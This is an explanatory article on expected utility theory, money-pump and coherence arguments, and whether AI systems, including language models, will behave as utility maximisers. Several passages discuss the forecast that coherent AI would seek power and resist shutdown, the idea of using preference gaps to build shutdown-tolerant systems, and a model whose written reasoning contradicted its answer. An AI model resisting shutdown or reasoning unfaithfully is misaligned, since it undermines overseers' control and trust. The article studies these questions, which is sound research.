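# Coherence theorems and expected utility in real AI systems

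## Preferences, utility functions and the question about AI

In economics and philosophy, expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It uses a utility function to describe what an agent wants, assigning higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. On this theory, a rational agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility.

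The theory entered discussions of artificial intelligence through Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will waste things it values. Many writers have concluded that advanced AI systems will act as expected utility maximisers. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues reported that the choices of existing language models, the systems behind today's chat assistants, fit utility functions, and that larger models fit them better. Whether this finding confirms the older argument depends on what the mathematics implies about choices, and on how well patterns in a system's answers predict its behaviour in new situations.

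### Preferences and the four axioms

A preference relation describes how an agent ranks one option against another. The usual notation A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. If B ≽ A also holds, the agent is indifferent between them; if not, it strictly prefers A.

Writers disagree about what a preference is. Many economists equate an agent's preferences with what it chooses or would choose. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better, which explains the choice but is distinct from it. Which view is right determines whether the axiom of completeness can fail at all.

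Completeness requires that for any two options the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. A diner who can rank every pair of dishes on a menu has complete preferences over the menu. But many sensible people cannot rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. If preferences are just choices, and the agent has to choose something, completeness holds automatically. A forced choice, meaning a question that lets a language model answer only "A" or "B", therefore cannot detect a gap in the model's preferences, because the model will give a letter whether or not it can rank the options.

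Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok for a holiday, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, should also prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam. With a finite set of options, completeness and transitivity are enough for a weak kind of utility function, because the options can be ranked from worst to best and labelled with any increasing sequence of numbers.

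These numbers represent only the order of the outcomes, so their averages aren't meaningful. Suppose one 50-50 gamble has outcomes labelled 2 and 4, and another has outcomes labelled 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If the top outcome is relabelled 10 instead of 5, the order of all four outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5 against 3. To cover gambles, the theory needs two more axioms about lotteries, which are options that assign stated probabilities to outcomes.

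Continuity says that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it finds exactly as good as getting B for certain. For example, a traveller who prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok and Bangkok to Cardiff might be indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. Many people doubt the axiom when C is death and the difference between A and B is ten dollars. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which means accepting a small risk of death for that amount.

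Under the independence axiom, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one a person prefers. If she prefers tea to coffee, she should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water. This is the axiom that people most famously break, even though it sounds harmless. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices like the following, in which an organiser draws one of a hundred numbered tickets and pays the prize shown in dollars.

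| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| L2 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| L3 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| L4 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is a sure thing, and L3 to L4, because both of those carry a risk of getting nothing. Within each pair the last column is the same, so independence requires the chooser to ignore it. Without that column, the two pairs are identical. In terms of expected utility, preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34 u(2,400) to exceed 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.01 u(0). Preferring L3 to L4 requires the reverse, so no utility function can produce both preferences.

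### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what follows when an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms. There is then a function u from outcomes to numbers such that, for any lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(x) u(x) ≥ Σ M(x) u(x),

where L(x) is the probability that L gives to outcome x and the sums run over all outcomes. The converse holds too: an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms.

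In outline, the proof starts by using completeness and transitivity to rank the outcomes. We assign utility 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. For any outcome x in between, continuity guarantees that there is a probability at which the agent is indifferent between x for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. We define u(x) as that probability. Independence allows us to replace every outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble without changing the agent's ranking. Each lottery then reduces to a gamble between the best and the worst outcome, in which the chance of the best is the sum in the formula. The agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, so it ranks lotteries by that sum.

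The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. On the holiday scale Amsterdam gets 0, Bangkok 3/4 and Cardiff 1, but 1, 4 and 5 would work equally well, since Bangkok is still three quarters of the way up. In general, the only changes allowed to u are multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to converting Celsius into Fahrenheit. So it means nothing in itself that a utility is negative, or that one agent's utilities are more spread out than another's. Ratios of differences within one agent's scale do have meaning, because they measure how much risk the agent would accept to move from one outcome to another.

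The proof also shows that the utility numbers come from the agent's preferences and summarise them. The 3/4 for Bangkok restates which lottery the traveller would swap for it, so it would be circular to say that she accepts Bangkok *because* its utility is 3/4. The theorem leaves open whether anything in her head corresponds to u. Some decision theorists hold that utility measures a real quantity, such as strength of desire, while others treat it as just a convenient description. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, says only that an agent that satisfies the axioms "behaves as if" it were maximising the expectation of a utility function.

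Another reason not to infer causes from choices is that a real agent acts on its own beliefs about what will happen, whereas the theorem takes the probabilities as given. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as its destination. Someone who saw only the flight could conclude that the drone had an ordinary goal and a bad map, or that it had a good map and wanted to put pizza on highways. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that preferences can determine both beliefs and utilities, but only given stronger axioms and a ranking of every conceivable assignment of outcomes to states of the world. Ordinary behaviour reveals far less than such a ranking, and Levine notes that, without further assumptions, many combinations of goals and beliefs fit it.

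### Representation theorems and coherence arguments

The von Neumann–Morgenstern result is a representation theorem, which is a proof that preferences satisfy certain axioms if and only if a utility function of a given kind can describe them. Andrews (2026) warns in *Revealed Rationality* that "representation" in this sense is unrelated to the "representations" inside a neural network. The theorem involves no trades, opponents or losses, and it does not show that violating an axiom is bad for anyone.

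A coherence argument is an argument that an agent is open to avoidable loss if it cannot be described as maximising expected utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates this with an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. Holding an apple, the agent will pay a little to swap it for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and more again to get the apple back. This is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards. The argument needs premises that the theorem does not, including that the agent will trade whenever it prefers what is on offer.

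Terms in the literature do not follow this division between theorem and argument. Levine calls the von Neumann–Morgenstern result the classical "coherence theorem" and separately offers the money pump as a reason to expect agents to obey it. LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page lists both Yudkowsky's essay "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities" and Elliott Thornley's "There are no coherence theorems", whose titles give some idea of how much usage varies. The theorem and the argument do coincide in a related result by Bruno de Finetti, which Andrews cites. It states that a set of probabilities obeys the laws of probability if and only if no combination of bets at those probabilities guarantees a loss. The loss is therefore part of the theorem itself, unlike in von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

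### How a language model answers

A language model is a neural network, a very large function with adjustable parameters called weights, which its developers first train to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. Given a question, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed rule turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ),

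where uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is a setting called temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Suppose that "A" scores one point higher than "B" and all other tokens are negligible. At temperature 1 the model answers "A" about 73 per cent of the time; at temperature 0.5, about 88 per cent. Its "choice" is a frequency, and the frequency depends partly on a dial that the user can turn.

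After a model has been trained to predict text, developers put it through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, gives it something like a consistent character, and rewards it for correct answers in mathematics and programming. Post-training and the prompt's wording together set a persona, the character that the model plays. Personas complicate any test of coherence, because the axioms apply to one agent at a time. Andrews suggests fixing a role for each batch of questions and looking for consistency within that role, because it is not clear that a model playing a weather forecaster should agree with the same model playing an investor.

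Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can help explain a choice, but it may not match it. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a small open model, Qwen-3-8B, had to choose between receiving 20 dollars and receiving 30, with "Indifferent" also allowed. In its written reasoning, the model went back and forth at length and settled on "Indifferent", reasoning that an AI cannot receive money. It then chose the 30 dollars. A researcher who recorded only the answers would count this as an ordinary preference for more money.

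A language model gets from the question to the scores by computing activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer of the network. Unlike the weights, the activations change from one question to the next. Researchers can read and alter them, so they can look inside a language model for a quantity that functions as a utility, which they cannot do with the traveller.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) use a model's logits as a utility index, because they are numbers and the model favours the option with the higher one. Within a single prompt, the ranking must be transitive because it orders options by number. Nothing in the architecture guarantees that rankings from separate prompts are consistent with each other, so that has to be tested. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models, none of which reasoned before answering, to choose between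 investment portfolios with different returns and risks. The rankings across prompts were almost perfectly transitive, but the strength of preference was much less steady. It shifted when an option moved to a different place in the menu, and when the researchers added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than both of the others.

### Three claims

People often conflate the theorem, a forecast about which systems will satisfy its axioms, and a claim about what those systems will do. Assessing each one requires different kinds of evidence.

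The theorem has a correct proof, which *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) sets out in Lean 4, software that checks each step mechanically. Because the theorem is mathematics, no experiment on language models could make it more or less certain. If every model ever built had circular preferences, the theorem would still be true but would not apply to them. A researcher who speaks of "validating a coherence theorem" by experiment can therefore only mean that the results support the forecast or the claim about action.

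The forecast is that capable AI systems will satisfy the axioms, or come close. Neither the theorem nor coherence arguments imply this, since, as AI Impacts notes, a flaw that exposes an agent to loss can persist. Testing the forecast requires choices gathered over many prompts, varied enough to give each axiom a chance of failing. Choices between sure outcomes can reveal cycles, but testing independence requires gambles, and no finite set of choices can refute continuity. Trends matter more than single scores because the forecast is about systems more capable than today's. Tak and colleagues tested several families of models on all four axioms and found higher compliance when the models reasoned first. This is mild support for the forecast, partly because some of their questions stated a clear goal, and a model can score well on those by working out the right answer. Buchanan and Foster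 stress the difference between such questions and ones where the ends themselves conflict. In the second kind, no answer is correct in the abstract, and a good reasoner may still have no stable preference.

The stronger claim is that such systems will act in the world to bring about what they rank highly. But a model might consistently answer that it would rather see a disease eradicated than a museum saved, and give other answers that fit the same utility function, without ever acting on that preference. If its owner gives it internet access and a pile of invoices to sort, it can just sort the invoices without breaking any axiom. Coherence also isn't necessary for pursuing a goal, since people who make Allais's choices still start companies and win elections.

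Evidence on this claim has to come from what a system does. Economists use "revealed preference" for any observed choice, and Buchanan and Foster apply the term to a single letter of output, but a narrower usage is better here. A stated preference is the option a model says it prefers when nothing follows from the answer, and a revealed preference is the option it picks when it must then act on the choice. Even revealed preferences in one setting may reflect a habit that happens to produce an outcome there, rather than pursuit of that outcome. Levine's test for the difference uses a thermostat that keeps a room warm by controlling a heater. If the thermostat is rewired to an air conditioner, it will call for more and more cooling as the room gets colder. A system that was pursuing a warm room would notice the change and do something else.

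## What money-pump arguments prove and where they stop

The forecast that capable AI systems will satisfy the axioms began with the argument that violating them wastes resources. In a 2007 paper on self-improving AI, Steve Omohundro claimed that an agent can avoid "vulnerabilities", or ways of losing resources for nothing, only if it maximises the expectation of some utility function. Yudkowsky later wrote that a large family of theorems all point to expected utility, so any agent that doesn't visibly squander what it values can be viewed as maximising expected utility.

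Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reduces the coherence argument to two premises. The first is that, according to certain theorems, an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies. It follows that these systems will act as if they maximise expected utility, and writers usually go on to predict that the systems will seek power and resist shutdown. Thornley objects that no theorem supports the first premise.

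### The pump for a cycle

Money pumps work best against circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent with these preferences that starts with A and pays $1 a swap can trade A for C, C for B and B for A, ending up with A again and $3 less. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a philosopher's defence of expected utility theory, uses a version in which the agent makes the first two swaps for free and pays a small sum only for the last.

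An agent in a money pump has lost something only if its preferences are about the items it trades. Thornley describes an agent that keeps paying to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting what it pays for if it cares about sequences of trades. So we can't derive a prediction from the argument until we specify what the agent's preferences are about.

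The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises a different problem. An agent that looked at all three trades in advance would see where they lead and refuse the first. But there are also pumps that work on an agent with foresight, the subject of *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020). Let A⁻ be A minus a fee so small that the agent still prefers A⁻ to B, and give the agent up to three choices:

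1. Take A⁻, or continue.
2. Take B, or continue.
3. Take C or A.

The agent reasons backwards from the end. At the last choice it would take C, which it prefers to A. The middle choice is therefore between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the opening choice one between A⁻ and B, so it takes A⁻. It has paid the fee, although it could have had A for free by continuing twice.

Committing to a plan at the start doesn't let the agent escape, because every plan ends in an outcome it ranks below another available one. A reader of Thornley's post wondered whether such an agent is irrational at all, since no option is the least bad. A forecast depends less on whether the agent is irrational than on whether it loses things it values, and agents with cyclic preferences do so in a wide range of situations. The argument that capable systems will mostly lack such preferences is therefore fairly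 strong.

Having no preference cycles is a weaker condition than transitivity. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but be indifferent between A and C. Someone can still pump this agent. Starting from C, it pays $1 for B and $1 for A, then accepts $1 to go back to C, leaving it $1 poorer. Thornley grants that this works. But if the agent is instead unable to compare A with C, it may refuse to swap A for C even when offered a dollar.

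### What the cited theorems establish

Thornley went through the theorems that writers on AI usually cite and found that none of them has the conclusion that the argument needs.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What the argument still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by expected utility | Any link between breaking an axiom and losing something |
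| Savage | A similar result that derives the probabilities from the preferences | The same link |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another representation theorem of this kind | The same link |
| Dutch book | Degrees of belief that break the laws of probability allow a set of bets with a guaranteed loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions have the structure of probabilities | Any loss, and any constraint on preferences |
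| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every circumstance a positive chance | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

The complete class theorem comes closest, because it connects expected utility with domination. Its proof describes a policy by the utility it yields in each circumstance. If the only circumstances are rain and sun, a policy worth 3 in rain and 5 in sun is the point (3, 5). If no available policy, including random mixtures of policies, beats this one, then a straight line through the point separates the available policies from the better, unavailable ones. The slope of the line gives probabilities of rain and sun at which the policy has the highest expected utility. Drawing the line requires a single number for each outcome, which incomplete preferences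 do not supply.

Omohundro's derivation has the same gap. Thornley reads it as omitting completeness, and so assuming that any agent without cyclic preferences can rank all options.

Many readers thought that Thornley's title was misleading. They use "coherence theorem" for any proof that an agent following certain principles has a certain property, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's result clearly qualifies. Arbital's explanatory page *Coherence theorems* defines the term about as broadly, as any theorem on which beliefs or behaviour must be consistent in some way or incur some penalty. One reader compared the post to an essay called "There are no voting impossibility theorems" that criticises everyone who has cited Arrow. Thornley replied that people may use the term as they like, but he rightly added that, on the broad meaning, the theorems do not establish the argument's first premise.

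A more substantial reply is that nobody claimed the axioms would hold without exception. A powerful AI system could violate them only in one trivial case that never comes up, and so fail the theorem's conditions while behaving like an expected utility maximiser for every practical purpose. Thornley answers that the single exception was only the simplest example. An agent can have any number of exceptions and still avoid dominated strategies, and an agent with many may behave quite differently from a maximiser.

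### A loss that the agent can avoid

Thornley calls these exceptions preferential gaps. An agent has a gap between two options if it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. To distinguish a gap from indifference, he suggests slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an eleventh. But someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album will probably still be torn if the egg comes with an extra dollar. A series of forced choices with small improvements might therefore reveal a gap.

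Gaps arise easily when an agent cares about two things and has no exact rate of exchange between them. In the comments on John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Thornley scores careers on love and money. Accounting gets 0 for love and 10 for money, while music gets 10 and 0. The agent accepts any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 on love, with the rest on money. Accounting wins 6 to 4 when love's weight is 0.4, and music wins 6 to 4 when it is 0.6. If accounting's money score goes up to 11, its totals rise to 6.6 and 4.4, but it still loses to music when love's weight is 0.6.

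The agent has a definite preference between two options only when they rank the same way under every acceptable weight. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, showed more generally that a standard system of axioms without completeness yields a set of expected utilities instead of a single one, so preferences still have plenty of structure without completeness.

Call the accounting job A, the same job at slightly lower pay A⁻, and the musician's job B. The agent prefers A to A⁻ and cannot compare B with either. It can trade A for B, and then B for A⁻. Neither trade goes against its preferences, so it might make both and end up with A⁻ when it could have kept A. According to Thornley, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997.

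The cyclic agent's preferences require it to make every trade in its pump, but this agent's preferences don't require either trade. It can protect itself by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it refuses A⁻ and remains a musician.

Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent choose against its own preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last choice. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between X and Y, and X is worse than A. The rule excludes X, so the agent must choose Y. This goes against its preferences only if it prefers X to Y. But then Y is also worse than A, by transitivity, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept A because turning it down could only lead to something worse.

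The rule needs a small amendment for gambles. Suppose the agent turns down $40 for a very good chance of $100, and the gamble pays nothing. Someone then offers the agent $39. Taken literally, the rule forbids the agent to accept, because $39 is worse than the $40 it turned down. After a reader raised a case like this, Thornley restricted the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since turning the option down.

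### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

Gustafsson tries to construct a pump in which a rational agent cannot avoid the loss. His main premise, decision-tree separability, is that only the outcomes an agent can still reach affect whether its choice is rational. When a musician chooses between B and A⁻, it therefore doesn't matter that A was once available, so taking A⁻ cannot be irrational. But the whole sequence from A to B to A⁻ is irrational, because it leaves the agent worse off than it needed to be. Gustafsson holds that an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational step, and here that step can only be giving up A. A rational agent must therefore keep A whenever the alternative is to move on to a choice between B and A⁻. He uses this requirement to build a longer pump in which an agent with a gap in its preferences has to take every step towards a loss.

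Separability has some appeal, since it is also the reasoning behind ignoring sunk costs. The requirement Gustafsson draws from it is harder to accept. Suppose someone has no preference between apples and bananas. She can have a banana now, or wait and choose between an apple and a slightly worse banana. On Gustafsson's view, she has to take the banana now, because if she waits she might pick the worse one. A reader of Thornley's post objected that she could wait and take the apple.

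Gustafsson uses separability to argue that rational agents *ought* to have complete preferences. To use it to predict that advanced AI systems *will* have them, we would need to know that these systems ignore the options they have turned down. A system that follows the blocking rule does not ignore them, and Thornley argues that advanced AI systems have good reason to follow this rule, since it protects them from money pumps without ever requiring them to choose against their preferences.

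In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson claims compelling pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, though not quite for continuity. But he acknowledges that his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they need new proofs if preferences can have gaps.

### Gains that the agent might miss

An agent can also do badly by passing up something better. Wentworth once proposed that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only for what it strictly prefers. This policy keeps it from moving from A to A⁻. But suppose B would lead to A⁺, the accounting job at higher pay. The agent refuses to trade A for B and never gets the raise. Wentworth and Lorell argue that this gives agents with gaps an incentive to get rid of them.

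In one example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other two. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If each agreed in advance to give up his veto, they could get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, which both would like. The pair would then have a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

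David may lose from this deal if offers of pepperoni are common. Suppose that over a hundred evenings, the vetoes would block 20 swaps from mushroom to anchovy and 40 from anchovy to pepperoni, and never both on the same evening. Without vetoes, the pair would have 20 fewer evenings of anchovy, David's favourite of the three. They can fix this by tossing a coin, when they make the agreement, to decide whether David gives up his veto. On average, 20 evenings of mushroom now become anchovy and 20 evenings of anchovy become pepperoni. They eat as much anchovy as before and in effect exchange 20 evenings of mushroom for 20 of pepperoni.

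Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any case in which an agent ranks two options and can compare neither with a third. If there is no such trio, the options fall into tiers. The agent has a strict preference between any two tiers and none within a tier, so numbering the tiers gives a utility function. An agent that keeps making these improvements will therefore end up with one. They present the argument as a sketch, and it assumes that both parties expect the same offers. Even if every step works, the tier numbers only rank sure outcomes, so the result falls short of expected utility.

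Thornley replied that the pair goes wrong by judging one trade at a time. He proposed that an agent compare whole sequences of trades and reject any sequence if another does at least as well on all of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. It can then choose freely among the rest. An agent that sees the route from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni will take it even with gaps in its preferences, so it has nothing to gain from an agreement. If it doesn't see the route, it won't know what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change.

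Wentworth objected that real agents are usually in between, able to plan ahead but not knowing which offers will come. John and David, for example, can't tell when they are offered anchovy whether pepperoni will follow. Thornley extended his rule to cover such cases. Suppose an accountant who moves to music has a 50 per cent chance of a later offer of A⁺ and would accept it one time in five. Moving is then a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of A⁺ and a 90 per cent chance of B. Its average career scores are 9 for love and 1.1 for money. With a weight of 0.4 on love, moving scores 4.26 and staying scores 6. With a weight of 0.6, moving scores 5.84 and staying scores 4. Because the better option depends on the weight, the agent has a gap between moving and staying, and it can stay without choosing anything it ranks lower.

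This can still look like a mistake, because if the agent would accept A⁺ whenever it was offered, moving would lead either to A⁺, which is better than A, or to B, which is not worse. Thornley answers that always preferring gambles like this would itself create a cycle. If B⁺ and B⁻ are slightly better and slightly worse versions of the musician's job, the agent would prefer B to a gamble between B⁻ and A⁺, that gamble to A, A to a gamble between A⁻ and B⁺, and this last gamble to B.

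The assumption that agents know their future trades is nevertheless the weakest part of Thornley's case, and he has partly conceded this. A reader described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C and has a gap between A and C. When offered a choice between A and C, it might take C, pay a penny to swap it for B, and pay another penny to swap B for A. It would end up with A but have two cents less than if it had taken A at once. An agent that foresaw these trades would take A at once, but it would also pay a penny for A at the start to avoid paying two pennies later. Thornley called that behaviour irrational, although not dominated. He added that he was now less sure that advanced AI systems would know their trades in advance, and that if they don't, the pump seems to work.

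An agent with complete preferences can also lose out because it does not know what options are coming. It might give up A in the hope of getting A⁺, then find that its only options are A⁻ and something worse. So a loss that results from not knowing future options does not show that the agent's preferences are defective, though it may still give the agent's designers a reason to change them.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or a training process could fill the gaps before the agent makes any trades. Whether this helps depends on which trades are likely. If routes from A through B to A⁺ are exactly as common as routes from B through A to B⁺, an agent that always picks A misses the improved option half the time, and so does one that always picks B. Thornley acknowledges a more awkward problem, that agents may have no reason to protect their gaps. An agent that prefers A to B has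 a reason to resist coming to prefer B, because it would then choose what it now ranks lower. An agent with a gap between them has no such reason, since it ranks neither option below the other.

### A theorem without trades

Critics of money pumps often point out that nobody is likely to offer a real AI system these trades. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, prove a small result that involves no trades or opponent. In their setting, a system moves from state to state, each action has only one possible result, and only the final state has value. They ask which policies are optimal for some assignment of values to the final states.

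A robot is in a building with a red, a blue and a green room. It can move from any room to any other in one step, but its policy is to stay where it is. If it starts in the red room, it stays there even though it could have moved to the blue one, so the policy is optimal only if the red room is worth at least as much as the blue. If it starts in the blue room, it stays there too, so the blue room must also be worth at least as much as the red. The same reasoning applies to the green room. The policy is therefore optimal only if all three rooms are equally valuable, and in that case every policy is optimal.

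The general proof works backwards from the end, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state reachable from it. Suppose two final states are reachable from each of two starting points, and the policy goes to one from the first starting point and to the other from the second. The policy can then be optimal only if the two final states have equal value. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only in the trivial case where they all have the same value. Otherwise, it is optimal for some non-trivial assignment of values.

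This is a coherence theorem in the broad sense, but it rules out very little. A policy can be inconsistent about ninety-nine of a hundred final states and still pass, as long as it reliably avoids the hundredth. The setting has no uncertainty, so the theorem can't show that a system weighs outcomes by their probabilities. Wentworth and Lorell say this is the main reason they call it a toy. The theorem also puts all the final states on a single scale of value, which amounts to assuming completeness. A robot whose preferences don't rank some rooms against each other could stay put and never give up anything it preferred.

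The restriction to final states also matters, because if the steps along the way could have value, any policy would be optimal for some utility function. Wentworth and Lorell accept this, and think coherence is informative mainly about agents that pursue distant outcomes. A commenter on the toy theorem asked why we should expect a superintelligence to be such an agent, and the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

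### Whether the gaps last

The blocking rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, which uses resources. The rule may also gradually remove the agent's freedom. An agent that has chosen A over B must afterwards act as if it prefers A to B⁻, a slightly worse version of B. A reader of Thornley's post argued that, after enough choices, such an agent will appear to have complete preferences. Thornley agreed that this would happen after a wide enough variety of choices, but said it could take a very long time or never happen.

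In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) defends incomplete preferences with formal proofs. His agents choose from the plans their preferences currently permit any that was not worse than another plan available at an earlier point. Their preferences need not be fully transitive, but they must contain no loop of "at least as good as" that includes a strict preference. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

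The result also holds under uncertainty. If the agent makes a fresh plan at every step, Petersen has to assume that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. He can drop that assumption if the agent reasons backwards from its last choice. Neither version covers an agent that is unaware of some future options. The case for preference gaps therefore depends on agents that plan and keep track of the options they have given up, while the case for completeness depends on agents that ignore forgone options or are unaware of future ones. The mathematics does not determine which kind of agent an AI developer will build.

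Petersen also asks whether his agents will lose their gaps over time. He and Eric Chen consider a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but only because it picked one of two acceptable plans, not because it came to prefer hay. Agents that don't know what options they will face are a harder case, because they can't include those options in a plan. Petersen proves that, in the cases he analyses, their gaps never close completely. No gaps close unless new options appear, and even then the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how many gaps can close.

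In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem to the beginning. The agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Someone who wants to use gaps in preferences to build a system that doesn't resist being switched off cares about how the system behaves after that point, so it makes little difference that another plan was once acceptable. Wentworth asked what preferences the agent's choices reveal.

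Petersen answered that the agent's choices may not reveal enough to settle the question. Offered A, A⁺ and B, the agent might take B. Someone who inferred that it prefers B to A⁺ would expect it to take B again, but the next time it might take A⁺.

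## When a fitted utility function predicts anything new

Suppose an AI system avoids all money pumps, and a utility function fits everything it has done so far. The function helps with forecasting only if it also predicts what the system will do next. Rohin Shah (2018) argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that it may predict nothing, because for any behaviour there is a utility function that fits it.

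### A utility function for everything

Shah starts from an agent's policy, the rule for what it does after any possible history of events. After each history, he assigns utility 1 to the action the policy takes and 0 to every other action. The agent then scores 1 at every step, and no other policy does as well. For a single run, an even simpler version assigns 1 to the history that actually occurs and 0 to all others.

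Shah applies this to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions. All three maximise a utility function, and nobody can exploit them, but none seems to be pursuing anything. Such an agent need not be stupid, since it could contain an excellent model of the world, and of how to change it, that never influences what it does. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a thing, but that is a claim about what people choose to build, and no theorem implies it.

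The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't rule out this construction. Most of them concern lotteries, and here every action leads to one known history, so the remaining requirement is transitivity. We can easily satisfy it by ranking the history the agent chose above the ones it passed up. In Thornley's example, an agent keeps paying to trade in a circle among three ice-cream flavours. Even that agent satisfies the axioms under this ranking, because it gets the history it ranks highest.

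The construction also weakens the common argument that a very capable system with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. A function that gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others might wrongly give 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe. This function is slightly wrong, but the error leads only to a stubbed toe. According to Shah, the argument works for errors about high-level concepts, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Functions built from such concepts are a small, special group, and they already describe a system with goals.

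He makes an exception for a system that contains an explicit utility function and calculates with it. He expects such a system to pursue goals most of the time, because an explicit function has to be fairly simple and simple functions tend to produce goal-directed behaviour. A system's choices alone may not reveal whether it contains such a function.

### Fixing the options in advance

In his construction, Shah chooses what counts as an outcome after seeing the behaviour. A reviewer of his post objected that this is a trivial way to use the theory, and gave the example of a bacterium swimming in search of food. If we specify beforehand that food and energy count, the claim that the bacterium uses them efficiently could be false. Shah accepted this. He had been arguing that, without further assumptions, we can't infer that a system has goals from the fact that it is intelligent.

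Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, also judged Shah's argument sound, but thought it missed a connection between coherence and goals. One candidate is simplicity. The twitching robot's utility function is just its list of movements rewritten, so it is as long as the behaviour and predicts nothing beyond it. A function that counts chess games won is short and also applies to games nobody has played yet. Shah replies to proposals like this that anyone who assumes an agent cares about something simple has already assumed that it has goals. That is a fair objection to a proof, but an experimenter can still treat the simple function as a guess and check it against the next game.

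Researchers who test language models fix the options by writing them down. They also have to treat "a museum is saved" as the same option whatever the alternative is. If "a museum, when the alternative was a library" and "a museum, when the alternative was a hospital" were separate options, no set of answers could contain a cycle, so none could violate transitivity. Philosophers call splitting options this way fine individuation.

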